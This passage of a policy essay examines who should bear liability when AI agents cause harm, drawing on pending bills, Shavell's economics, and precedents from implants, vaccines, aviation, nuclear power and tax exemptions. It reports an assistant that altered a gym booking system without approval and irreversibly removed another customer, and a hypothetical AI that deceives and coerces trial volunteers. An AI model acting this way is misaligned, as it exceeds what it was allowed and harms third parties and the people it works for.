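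Trahan released a narrower draft, the CLAIM Act, on October 7, 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue them. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* also describes it as draft legislation. Making it easier to sue a developer gives third parties less than the other draft's rule that the developer must pay.

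Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents. Hawley pitched the idea at a hearing on September 30, and the next day Graham (2026) reported the bill's introduction in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

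Hawley also joined Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, in introducing the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate in 2025. It would settle the argument over whether AI is a product by classifying it as one. Developers would be liable for defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken promises about their systems. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that in some cases a court could infer that a design defect caused the harm. The bill, which has not become law, borrows from a model statute of the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that also opposes taxes aimed at AI.

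### The waiting list

An Australian man known as Andrew used an AI assistant to book his gym classes. According to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, he was using OpenClaw, free software that people run on their own computers and connect to an AI company's model. He then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. ABC News reported the result on August 10, 2026, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, summarized it the next day. The assistant had altered the booking system without approval, reserved classes beyond the period the gym allowed, and removed another customer from the list. It could not undo the removal.

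Suppose the other customer missed a $30 class and the studio spent $2,000 checking and repairing its records. These amounts are invented, but the case is instructive because few people would hire a lawyer over losses this small. The table shows the likely result under each rule.

| Rule | The other customer's $30 | The studio's $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Present common law | A refund or credit from the studio, if the customer had paid | Andrew, if his membership terms cover it |
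| RISE Act | No change | No change |
| CLAIM Act draft | Easier to sue the developer | Easier to sue the developer |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The developer | The developer |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No claim | No claim |

Under present law the studio's best claim is against Andrew. His membership contract probably forbids tampering with bookings, and a breach of contract usually doesn't require fault. He could argue that he never told the assistant to tamper with anything, but he chose it, gave it access to his account and asked it to move him up the list. The studio has no contract with the developers of the model or OpenClaw. A negligence claim against them would be hard to win because courts in both Australia and America are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses between strangers. A US hacking statute allows private suits, but usually only for losses of at least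 $5,000. If the studio decides that pursuing a customer for $2,000 is bad business, it bears the loss itself.

The RISE Act would make no difference because Andrew was booking a class for himself. Even if he were a physiotherapist using the assistant to book a rehabilitation class for a patient, the developer's immunity would be doubtful. The bill defines an error as output or action that is false, misleading or incomplete in a foreseeably harmful way, or as a failure to perform a promised task. The assistant performed the task but used improper means, and an immunity written for mistaken advice is a poor fit for that.

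The CLAIM Act is meant for people like the other customer and the studio, who are not parties to the contract between Andrew and the AI company. It would give them a better chance against the developer, but a $30 claim still wouldn't be worth bringing unless many victims could sue together. The SAFE AI Act's rule on unintended actions against third parties fits the case almost exactly. Both drafts would also have to account for the agent having more than one maker. If the model behaved as designed and OpenClaw gave it too much freedom, holding the model's developer liable would not address the cause, while OpenClaw's volunteers might have no money to pay. The RISE Act defines a developer as anyone who creates, modifies or distributes an AI product, so it could cover both the model's developer and the volunteers.

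Even with its presumptions, the EU directive would give the studio no compensation, because nobody was hurt, the waiting list was business data, and the studio is a company.

A human assistant who had done the same thing could have been sued, and so could the assistant's employer if the act was part of the job. Software has no liability of its own, and a victim without a contract may have nobody to claim against. The present rules are not lenient toward Andrew, who can be liable for an act he neither ordered nor foresaw. Any carve-out mainly benefits the companies behind the agent.

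### Shopping agents and the sales tax

An agent that shops raises the same question of who is responsible for the sale. If it buys a defective battery for its user, the company that runs it probably isn't the seller in states where that depends on who owned the goods, although the reasoning in *Bolger* could make it liable if it also handled payment and delivery. The tax rules are clearer when an agent visits a shop's website and pays with its user's card. The shop is the seller and must collect sales tax if it has nexus with the buyer's state, just as if a person had placed the order. The delivery address normally determines the rate, regardless of where the agent's servers are.

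Who must collect sales tax may change if the purchase takes place inside a chatbot. Marketplace facilitator laws make a platform collect tax on its merchants' sales, but states define a facilitator differently. California's definition covers a company that contracts with merchants, helps communicate offers and acceptances between them and buyers, and does at least one other listed activity, such as listing products or taking orders. New York's definition covers a platform that provides the place where the sale happens and collects the buyer's money, directly or through a contractor.

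Suppose an AI company shows a merchant's $100 lamp in a chat and passes the order to the merchant, who charges the buyer's card. In California the AI company could be a facilitator, and if so it would have to collect the tax itself once its sales there passed the threshold. In New York it probably would not be one, because it never handles the money. If it bought the lamp and resold it to the user, it would be an ordinary retailer in both states.

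Both definitions require an agreement with the merchant. An independent web agent has none, so it can buy from any merchant without becoming a facilitator. This affects sellers below the sales thresholds, whose customers pay tax at checkout on Amazon but not on the sellers' own websites.

Few shoppers would hunt for such sellers by hand, but an agent told to find the lowest final price could check thousands of them in seconds. That could bring back a small version of the advantage online sellers had under *Quill*. Any one seller would find it hard to grow this way, because it would lose the advantage once its sales passed the threshold, but agents could get around that limit by spreading orders across many small sellers.

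Platforms may resist agents that shop for their users. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over a browser agent that shopped in customers' Amazon accounts. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would require large platforms to admit agents that their users have authorized, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). If an agent buys on Amazon, Amazon still collects the sales tax. If it buys from a small seller that doesn't collect the tax, it could keep the receipt and fill in the use-tax line on the buyer's state return, which few people have ever done themselves.

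## Whether liability slows adoption or makes it safer

Liability rules for an AI agent's mistakes affect how carefully a company uses the agent and how much it uses it, which economists call care and activity. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) showed that negligence and strict liability can both lead people to take care, but only strict liability gives them the right incentive to limit the activity.

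Shavell gives the example of driving, where even careful drivers sometimes hit pedestrians. Under negligence, a driver who took due care pays nothing for these accidents, so he considers only his own benefit when deciding how much to drive. Under strict liability, he pays for every accident, so he drives only when the trip is worth more to him than the expected harm to pedestrians. In business, strict liability has the same effect by raising prices. If careful taxi firms pay nothing for the accidents that still happen, fares are too low and people take too many taxis.

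### One agent under three rules

Suppose an AI agent saves its deployer $15 on each task but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $20,000 of harm to outsiders. The expected harm is $20 a task. A $4 check on each task cuts the chance to 1 in 4,000 and the expected harm to $5. A deployer who skipped the check would be careless, since $4 would have prevented $15 of expected harm.

| Rule | What the deployer does | Deployer gains | Outsiders lose | Society gains |
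|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Uses the agent, skips the check | $15 | $20 | −$5 |
| Negligence | Uses the agent with the check | $11 | $5 | $6 |
| Strict liability | Uses the agent with the check | $6 | $0 | $6 |

Immunity is the only rule under which society would be better off without the agent. Negligence and strict liability lead to the same behavior here and differ only in who bears the remaining $5. They lead to different behavior on tasks where the agent saves less. If it saves $7, a deployer under negligence runs the check and keeps $3, while outsiders lose $5. Under strict liability, the deployer would lose $2, so it does not use the agent.

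Now suppose the deployer has 20,000 tasks, with savings spread evenly from nothing to $20 and the same risk on each.

| Rule | Tasks given to the agent | Expected accidents | Society gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | 20,000 | 20 | −$200,000 |
| Negligence | 16,000 | 4 | $48,000 |
| Strict liability | 11,000 | 2.75 | $60,500 |

Strict liability slows adoption the most and leaves society best off. Agents do 5,000 more tasks under negligence than under strict liability, but the agent saves between $4 and $9 on each of them, less than the $9 that the check and the remaining harm cost together.

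That result assumes that the old way of doing the tasks harmed nobody. If a clerk's mistakes also cost outsiders $5 a task and nobody made the employer pay, handing the job to a checked agent would add no harm, and strict liability on the agent alone would block 5,000 worthwhile switches. An employer usually pays only for a clerk's careless mistakes, so the fair comparison is between the uncompensated harm from the clerk and the uncompensated harm from the agent.

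Shavell offers other ways to limit activity. Under negligence, courts could demand slightly more care than seems worthwhile. If they also required a $1 precaution in the example that prevented only 90 cents of harm, society's gain would rise from $48,000 to $51,000, because the extra dollar would make 1,000 of the least useful tasks unprofitable. Shavell notes in a footnote that a tax on the activity could limit it where negligence fails to. The right tax in the example would be $5 a task. A tax on AI companies' revenue, like Casar's, would be a poor substitute because it would charge as much for harmless uses as for dangerous ones.

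He also shows that the rule matters less when the victims are customers. Diners who knew each restaurant's risk of food poisoning would avoid the dirty ones, so restaurants would be careful even without liability. If diners knew only the average risk, no restaurant could profit from being cleaner. Customers of AI companies are probably closer to the second case, and the people who receive bookings or payments from AI agents are not customers of those companies.

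His model assumes that courts judge care accurately, that lawsuits cost nothing and that whoever causes the harm can pay for it. It also shows that no liability rule can be perfect when victims can also reduce the risk, because injurers and victims can't both bear the whole loss.

American courts rarely apply strict liability outside defective products. They generally reserve it for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, calls the second condition a mistake. Under that condition, AI agents would become less likely to face strict liability as more people used them, although total harm would probably be growing.

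### Suppliers that stopped selling to implant makers

The best evidence that liability can stop useful products comes from medical implants. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants began to break up inside patients. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer worth about five cents in each one. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but that took ten years and cost more than $40 million, compared with total sales for jaw implants of a few thousand dollars.

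DuPont, Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to serve implant makers. They gave up very little, because implants brought in about 0.005% as much revenue as their other markets.

Galasso and Luo measured the effect by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose failures had started the lawsuits. The two groups moved together until 1990, after which implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. The number of implant operations held up, so patients did not seem to be avoiding implants. American companies' patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could buy from foreign suppliers. DuPont's own polymer research did not decline.

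Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices would have been worth at least $4.1 billion a year. They call the calculation illustrative, and it does not fully account for the injuries those devices might have caused.

Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. It lets a supplier get out of a lawsuit early if it took no part in designing, testing or making the implant and its material was not defective. Patients can still sue the implant's maker. Suppliers had invoked the Act five times by 2016 and won each time. Implant patents caught up with those for other devices four or five years after the Act passed. This recovery is weaker evidence than the earlier decline, because implant makers had also found new suppliers and promised to cover the old ones' legal costs.

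The same two economists found the opposite effect for doctors in *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo 2017), which examined state laws that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits. Where states capped damages for pain and suffering, there were about 14% fewer patents for medical instruments, according to a Cato Institute brief on the research. The likely reason is that doctors who fear lawsuits buy equipment that prevents injuries, which gives inventors a reason to develop it. The effect was strongest in the specialties where doctors were most likely to be sued, and the caps did not seem to change the number of patents of the very highest or lowest quality.

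*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) examines how lawsuits affected 45 large device makers from 1995 to 2020. While a major group of lawsuits was under way, usually for about seven years, the defendants were about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new product in the same category. Applications recovered soon after the litigation ended. The companies did not slow down in other categories or file fewer patents, and devices introduced during or after the lawsuits were less often linked to deaths and injuries.

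These results fit together if the effect of liability depends on who can reduce the risk. Doctors and device makers could reduce injuries, and the threat of lawsuits pushed them toward safer products. DuPont could do little about the design of a jaw implant except stop supplying the polymer. Galasso and Luo suggest that AI could see similar withdrawals, since large companies supply general-purpose inputs to many small ones that could go bankrupt. The comparison works well for a cloud company that rents out servers, but less well for a model's developer, which largely decides how the model behaves and makes its money by selling access to it.

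### What vaccine, aircraft and nuclear companies gave in return

In the early 1980s parents sued vaccine makers over injuries they blamed on childhood vaccines, and Congress feared shortages. Manning (1996) estimates that by 1985 the change in liability had left about a million fewer children properly immunized against diphtheria, whooping cough, tetanus and polio. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 protected the makers but gave injured people another way to be compensated. Anyone claiming more than $1,000 must first file against the government (Congressional Research Service, *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters*, 2026). Claimants do not have to prove fault. If their injury appears in an official table and began within the listed time, they do not have to prove that the vaccine caused it.

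A tax of 75 cents on each vaccine dose pays for the awards. Someone who rejects the outcome can still sue the maker, but generally not over unavoidable side effects. The program has paid about $5.6 billion since 1988, including lawyers' fees, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the federal health agency that runs it. It has compensated 13,310 claims and dismissed 13,360. Among claims filed between 2006 and 2024, it compensated about two for every million doses distributed.

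People injured by vaccines also gave something up under the federal compensation program. It pays a fixed $250,000 for a death, awards no punitive damages, and takes two to three years on average to decide a claim. The law allows only eight special masters to decide claims, and more than 3,400 cases were pending in September 2025.

Philipson and Sun found that the program lowered vaccine prices without affecting vaccine safety. They argue that Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requirements already forced companies to be careful, so lawsuits raised prices and added little safety. The program's effect on new vaccines is less clear. In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, Finkelstein found 2.5 times as many clinical trials after the program and two other policy changes, but those two changes increased demand. One was a recommendation that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine,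 and the other was Medicare's decision to pay for flu shots. She found no rise in earlier-stage research. Danzon and Pereira find that high fixed costs and competition, as well as lawsuits, contributed to companies leaving the business.

No agency approves AI agents before sale as the FDA approves vaccines, so under an AI version of this bargain, removing lawsuits would remove more of the pressure to be careful. It would also be hard to write a table of injuries for software that can do tasks as different as booking classes and moving money. The tax would be easier to adapt, since Shavell, in a footnote, recommends a fee on each risky use.

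Makers of small aircraft gave much less in return for their protection. FlightGlobal reported that their claims and legal costs had reached $210 million a year by the 1980s, partly because a company could be sued over a plane it had built in the 1930s. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most suits against the manufacturer once a plane was 18 years old. The Act created no fund for the injured, but it preserved claims by people who were not on board, the strangers in Shavell's analysis.

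American manufacturers shipped 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 but only 928 in 1994. GAO's *General Aviation* (2001) reports that they shipped 2,816 in 2000. The experts GAO consulted called the Act the biggest reason for the recovery, but also credited a strong economy and the growing popularity of shared ownership of business planes. The average price of a new piston-engine plane rose 25% between 1994 and 1999, after inflation.

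*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) studied safety by comparing planes on either side of the 18-year limit, using a sample of 20,000 aircraft and records from 1982 to 2003. A plane doesn't change when it turns 18, and its manufacturer can do little to improve it by then, but its owner can no longer count on compensation from the manufacturer after a crash. Accidents became less likely once the manufacturer was protected. Owners flew older planes less, especially at night, and more often wore seat belts and filed flight plans. In the version published later, the chance of an accident fell by about 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

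The carve-out improved safety, but the gain probably depended on who controlled the risk. GAO attributes more than two-thirds of small-aircraft accidents to pilot error. The study can't show whether manufacturers took less care over new planes, because it was designed to hold their choices constant. For AI, the lesson applies best to harm that careful users can prevent, such as giving an agent access to a bank account it doesn't need, and less to flaws in the model itself, which users can't do much about.

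Nuclear operators, whose liability Congress capped in 1957, accepted the heaviest obligations. They must buy the largest private insurance policy available. If an accident costs more than the policy covers, all reactor owners must contribute up to roughly $160 million for each reactor they own. After a severe accident, operators give up most of their legal defenses, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

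Each nuclear operator has a reason to care how the others run their plants, because it could have to pay for their accidents. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, for which insurers paid about $71 million, the companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's reactors. The liability cap's effect on safety is hard to isolate because federal regulators license and inspect every plant and no American reactor operates without the cap. The cap did not guarantee growth, since utilities ordered many reactors in the 1960s and early 1970s and then almost none for three decades while it stayed in force.

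### Uncertain liability and heavy liability

DuPont never lost at trial over the jaw implants. It left the market because it could not predict how many more suits it would face or what defending them would cost. Uncertain liability has a different effect from heavy liability, and uncertainty alone can delay adoption.

Suppose a company can spend $100,000 to set up an agent that will handle 10,000 tasks a year for five years. The agent saves $8 a task after the cost of checking, or $80,000 a year. If the company knows it will owe $5 a task for harm, it gains $30,000 a year, which leaves $50,000 over the five years after setup costs. It should start at once, because waiting a year would reduce that total to $20,000.

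Now suppose a court will decide in a year whether companies like this one owe nothing or $10 a task, with even odds. The average is still $5. If the company starts now, it can expect to clear $30,000 in the first year. It then has an even chance of making $320,000 over the next four years or shutting the agent down, for an expected gain of $90,000. If it waits for the ruling and sets up the agent only if it owes nothing, it has an even chance of making $220,000. Its expected gain is then $110,000, so it waits.

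The delay comes entirely from the uncertainty, and a company that dislikes risk would have even more reason to wait. If the law had fixed the charge at $5.50 a task, 10% above the average, the company would still have started at once. Lawmakers could therefore speed up adoption somewhat by settling who pays, even if AI companies end up paying more. Immunity also removes the uncertainty, but it takes away the reason to run the $4 check.

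Surveys of companies seldom show whether liability slows adoption or makes it safer. In a 2020 survey for the European Commission, 43% of firms that planned to use AI but hadn't yet done so named liability for potential damage as an outside obstacle, making it the most common one. In Deloitte's survey of 2,773 business leaders, published in January 2025, the most common barrier to generative AI was worry about complying with regulations, which 38% chose, up from 28% in early 2024. That worry is more about regulators than about lawsuits from victims. In Allianz's survey of risk managers in January 2026, AI rose from tenth place to second among the risks they feared most. But a company can fear a risk and adopt the technology anyway, and none of the surveys shows how many projects companies dropped because of the threat of lawsuits.

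Insurance is better evidence because someone has to risk money on an opinion. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries in 2025. More than 90% wanted cover for the risks of generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it.

Many insurers have instead moved to exclude AI from their coverage. Verisk, which writes the standard forms that much of the American industry uses, issued optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies starting in January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of business policy. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had sought regulators' permission to offer exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet.

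Insurers may exclude a risk even when a company's expected losses from it aren't large. They can price a frequent, familiar loss, such as a burst pipe, but may refuse a rare one whose size they can't estimate. They also depend on losses being independent, and a flaw in one widely used AI model could lead thousands of customers to make claims on the same day. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could handle a $400 million loss at one company, but not an AI agent's mishap that set off 10,000 losses at once.

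Other insurers sell coverage for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment, for example if a chatbot's accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. One wrong answer, like the one Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt, would not by itself trigger a payout. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, tests agents against its own safety standard and arranges insurance for those that pass.

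Such policies turn an uncertain liability into a known yearly cost, as in the example with the fixed charge. They can also encourage safety if an insurer charges less for an agent with good checks. That works only while someone can sue the policyholder, since an immune company has no such liability to insure.

### Harm that no company could pay for

Liability is a weak deterrent when the possible damage exceeds everything a company owns. Suppose a developer worth $2 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so a precaution that cost $10 million a year and halved the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year. But the developer can't lose more than $2 billion, so its own expected loss is only $2 million a year, and the precaution would save it $1 million. Even under strict liability, the precaution would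 cost the developer more than it saved.

Lawmakers could require developers to carry insurance. With $10 billion of cover and a premium that followed the risk exactly, the precaution would save the developer about $6 million a year, counting the reduced risk to its own assets, but that is still less than the precaution costs. Bigger developers have more to lose, but damage from the largest disasters that AI researchers discuss would exceed any company's assets, and the worst of them might leave no one alive to bring a claim.

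Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a way around the problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a smaller accident reveals a risk of disaster, he would have courts charge the developer for that risk through punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and pressures people into joining, and some of them fall ill. Their injuries may be modest, but the developer has released a system that will deceive and coerce people, and was lucky that the consequences were no worse.

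Suppose the same flaw in the developer's system would cause 100 small accidents, each doing $1 million of harm, for every disaster. The developer could then expect a small accident about once in ten years. To make it bear the $100 million of expected harm each year, a court would have to award about $1 billion for each small accident. The developer could pay that, and it would buy the $10 million precaution because halving the number of accidents would save it $50 million a year.

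A punitive award of $1 billion on top of $1 million in compensation could be unconstitutional. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process, and ruled in 2007 that juries may not punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case. Some precedent supports Weil. In 1993 the Court upheld an award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage. But that scheme threatened the person who sued, while the damages Weil proposes would mostly reflect danger to other people. Most states also reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, so his plan would probably need new legislation.

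The amount would also be hard to set. A jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. An award based on a bad guess could bankrupt a developer over a minor accident, and uncertainty over such awards could drive away suppliers, as it did in the implant industry. Defenders of the plan can answer that leaving the risk out of the calculation amounts to guessing that it is zero.

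Damages for small accidents reduce the risk of a disaster only if the two share a cause. If a filter stops an agent from harassing trial volunteers but leaves it just as likely to deceive, the developer avoids the damages and the danger remains. Weil would therefore make the damages largest where the precautions that prevent the small accident would also prevent the large one. The principle is sensible, but courts would have to decide which precautions do both, and AI researchers still disagree about that.

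A developer facing a possible $1 billion award would also have a strong reason to hide small accidents or settle them quietly. Mandatory reporting could help, but if nobody suffers a loss, as when Anthropic's model filed visa applications that the government never processed, there may be no one with grounds to sue. And if the first serious failure is a disaster, the damages come too late to prevent it. Requiring tests before release would not depend on an earlier accident.

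## Whether a carve-out can be withdrawn later

Lawmakers who misjudge a new technology can correct the law later, at least in theory. The infant-industry argument for sheltering a new technology depends on their ability to do so. The *Quill* rule had no end date, and Congress was free to change it but never did. The rule lasted 26 years, until the Supreme Court abolished it.

### The bills that failed

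Members of Congress introduced three bills on the subject in 2011, according to Mondaq's *US Senate Approves Marketplace Fairness Act*. Each would have let a state make out-of-state sellers collect its tax once it had simplified its rules. None became law. A new version of one of them, the Marketplace Fairness Act, passed the Senate by 69 votes to 27 on May 6, 2013. Neither chamber had approved any version before, according to *Senate Passes Online Sales Tax Bill; House to Decide Its Fate* (Holeywell, 2013).

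A state could use the new power only if it adopted uniform definitions and filing rules or met minimum standards, including free software for sellers. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Internet Sales Tax Fairness* adds that the bill exempted sellers with less than $1 million a year in out-of-state sales.

Bob Goodlatte, the Virginia Republican who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, said the bill was not "sufficiently simplified yet", Digital Commerce 360 reported. That September he published seven principles for any such bill, including simplicity, tax competition and "no regulation without representation", according to the Sales Tax Institute's *Federal Government Introduces New Remote Seller Bill*. LegiScan's *US SB743*, a log of the Senate bill's progress, ends on June 14, 2013, when the House sent the bill to a subcommittee.

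Goodlatte's objection had some merit, since thousands of places set their own rates. But he didn't have to win a vote, because the exemption continued unless Congress acted. To end it, critics needed both chambers and the president to approve a bill, which a single committee could block. By 2017 members were also proposing opposing bills. Belenky's *Amazon, "Kill Quill," and the Two Bills* describes two that would have let states tax distant sellers and a third that would have written the physical-presence rule into federal law.

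### Why Amazon changed sides

Amazon fought the states one at a time over collecting sales tax and usually settled for a delay. South Carolina and Tennessee let it put off collecting in return for warehouses, and Texas dropped its claim for back taxes. In California, Amazon backed a ballot campaign against a 2011 law requiring it to collect, then abandoned the campaign when legislators postponed the law by a year.

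By May 2013 Amazon, state officials and large retailers all supported the Marketplace Fairness Act (Bishop-Henchman, *Senate Approves Expanding State Tax Authority on Internet Sales*). Amazon had to start charging sales tax in states where it opened warehouses to speed up delivery, so it had less of its exemption left to lose. In 2011 it charged tax to about 11% of households. If taxing the rest had cut their spending by the 9.4% that Baugh and colleagues measured, ending the exemption would have cost Amazon about 8% of its sales. By 2014, when it taxed 69% of households, the loss would have been about 3%, and by 2018 only 0.2%.

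Rivals without warehouses still had the full advantage of not charging sales tax. Newegg's sales to the households in Baugh and colleagues' study rose 13% when Amazon began to charge them tax, and a federal law would have removed that gain. Amazon had already paid for the systems to collect tax in many states, an expense its smaller competitors still faced. The bill's $1 million exemption would also have covered many of the independent merchants who pay Amazon fees on their sales.

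The remaining defenders included online sellers without shops, such as Wayfair, Overstock and Newegg, which South Dakota later sued. eBay, whose merchants are mostly small, wanted Congress to raise the cutoff for small sellers to $10 million. Bishop-Henchman also lists senators from states without a sales tax, most Tea Party Republicans, and most conservative and libertarian campaign groups.

A company that benefits early from an exemption can therefore come to support reform, but only after it has gained most of the advantage the exemption offered. Similarly, a large AI developer might one day support ending a liability exemption because it could afford insurance and lawyers that a newer rival could not.

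### From three years to permanent

Congress first passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act's moratorium for only three years. The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* traces what followed.

| When Congress acted | New end date | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | October 2001 | Original moratorium, which let states keep access taxes they already had |
| 2001 | November 2003 | None |
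| 2004 | November 2007 | Added DSL, a type of broadband, and left out internet phone calls |
| 2007 | November 2014 | Removed protection for old access taxes that states had since repealed |
| 2014 and 2015, five times | Between December 2014 and October 2016 | None |
| 2016 | None | Ended all remaining state access taxes from mid-2020 |

The early renewals worked partly as reviews. The 2004 renewal, for example, settled whether states could tax DSL as a telephone service, as states had begun to do. It came about a year after the moratorium lapsed, because the House wanted a permanent ban and the Senate wanted four years (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends Internet Tax Moratorium to 2007*). The 2014 and 2015 renewals were mostly clauses in spending laws, and one lasted only 11 days. A senator who objected to such a clause would have had to vote against funding the government.

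Congress made the moratorium permanent when the case for it was probably at its weakest. Leaving connections untaxed might help the whole network while few people are online, because each new user makes the network more useful to the others. By 2013, however, only 4% of adults earning more than $75,000 were offline. The share was 24% among adults earning less than $30,000, but only about 6% of people offline blamed the cost. States could have raised up to $6.5 billion a year in revenue, according to one estimate. The Tax Adviser reported that the Senate passed the permanent version by 75 votes to 20 as part of a broader law on customs and trade.

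Temporary exemptions are often extended, as bonus depreciation was. In 1957, Congress capped liability for nuclear accidents for ten years, and the latest extension runs to 2065.

### Temu, Shein and the $800 parcel

The same 2016 law enlarged another exemption. Since 1938 customs officers had been able to admit very cheap goods duty-free, because collecting the duty cost more than it raised. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption* (2026) gives the limit as $1 at first, $5 from 1978, $200 from 1993 and $800 from 2016. The agency processed 139 million exempt shipments in 2015 and 1.36 billion in fiscal year 2024.

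Shein, a fashion retailer founded in China, and Temu, a discount marketplace that opened in the United States in 2022, grew quickly under the $800 limit. A chain that imported 10,000 shirts worth $10 each in a container owed duty on $100,000 of goods, while a website that mailed the same shirts from China to 10,000 buyers owed none. Exempt shipments were worth $54.5 billion in 2023, according to *The Value of De Minimis Imports* (Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal, 2024).

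Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon Didn’t Pay Tax Then, Temu Doesn’t Now* compared the two companies' exemptions and predicted that Temu, like Amazon, would outgrow its exemption before losing it. About 20% of Temu's sales already came from local warehouses, and duty had been paid on that stock when it was imported.

President Trump ended the parcel exemption for goods from China and Hong Kong in May 2025, and on July 30 he ordered its suspension for all countries from August 29. Congress had already passed a law repealing it from July 2027. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs Trump had imposed under the same emergency powers, but it did not rule on the exemption. Customs then suspended the exemption under its own authority, and a trade court upheld Trump's suspension on August 13, as AFP's *Trump allowed to suspend de minimis exemption, U.S. court rules* (2026) reported.

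The effect on Temu and Shein was large. Fortune (2025) reported that Temu's daily users in the United States fell 52% and Shein's 25% after May, and that both companies had to raise prices. Shein has since lost ground more slowly. Reuters' *Factbox-Shein reveals financials, valuation in Hong Kong IPO filings* (2026) reported that its American revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 14% lower than a year earlier, but its worldwide revenue rose 1.1%. The prediction that these companies could survive without the exemption was right, but Temu was clearly still relying on it. New tariffs on Chinese goods arrived in the same year, so these figures reflect more than the loss of the exemption.

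Customs has made conflicting statements about shipment volumes. It told CNN that arrivals had fallen from roughly 4 million packages a day to about 1 million by late August 2025, according to eMarketer's *Online shopping habits shifted after the US closed the de minimis loophole*. In June 2026 it wrote that there had been "no reduction" in low-value shipments. Its revenue figures are closer to the first account. Supply Chain Dive reports that customs collected just over $1 billion on 246 million parcels between the May change and mid-December, or about 1.1 million parcels a day at $4 each. That count is incomplete because parcels from other countries stayed exempt until late August. Some of the missing parcels became bulk freight. UPS carried 34.8% less between China and the United States in May and June than a year earlier, and an executive quoted by S&P Global (2025) said that businesses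 had moved small packages into bulk shipments.

The abrupt end also disrupted mail service in ways that had little to do with price. Fortune reported that postal traffic to the United States was still down 70.7% five weeks after the August change, and 88 members of the UN's postal agency had suspended some or all service while they worked out the new procedures.

Costa Rica offers better evidence on prices and jobs. In May 2021 it dropped an exemption for personal shipments worth up to $500, as a side effect of joining a regional customs code. *De Minimis as a Constraint on Retail Market Power* (Argente, Méndez and Van Patten, 2026) combines records of individual parcels with shops' electronic invoices. The average tax on these shipments rose by 8 percentage points, and the value that consumers imported fell by about half. Shops whose customers had ordered most from abroad raised their prices,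 sold more and took bigger margins, but they did not pay more for their stock, raise wages or hire more people.

Prices rose most where shoppers had few alternatives, usually in poorer neighborhoods, although richer households had ordered more parcels. The study is preliminary and covers one small country, but it gives reason to doubt that ending an exemption will bring back shop jobs. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal had predicted that ending the American exemption would also hurt poorer shoppers most, in that case because people in poorer areas were more likely to order exempt parcels from China.

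### Dates, thresholds, triggers and reviewers

Lawmakers can write an end date into an exemption, but Congress can easily extend it, as it did with the internet moratorium. End dates did work in South Carolina and Tennessee, where Amazon began collecting sales tax when its exemptions ran out. Those deals covered a single company that had already built its warehouses, and competing shops had good reason to oppose renewal. An exemption for a whole industry would have more supporters pushing to renew it.

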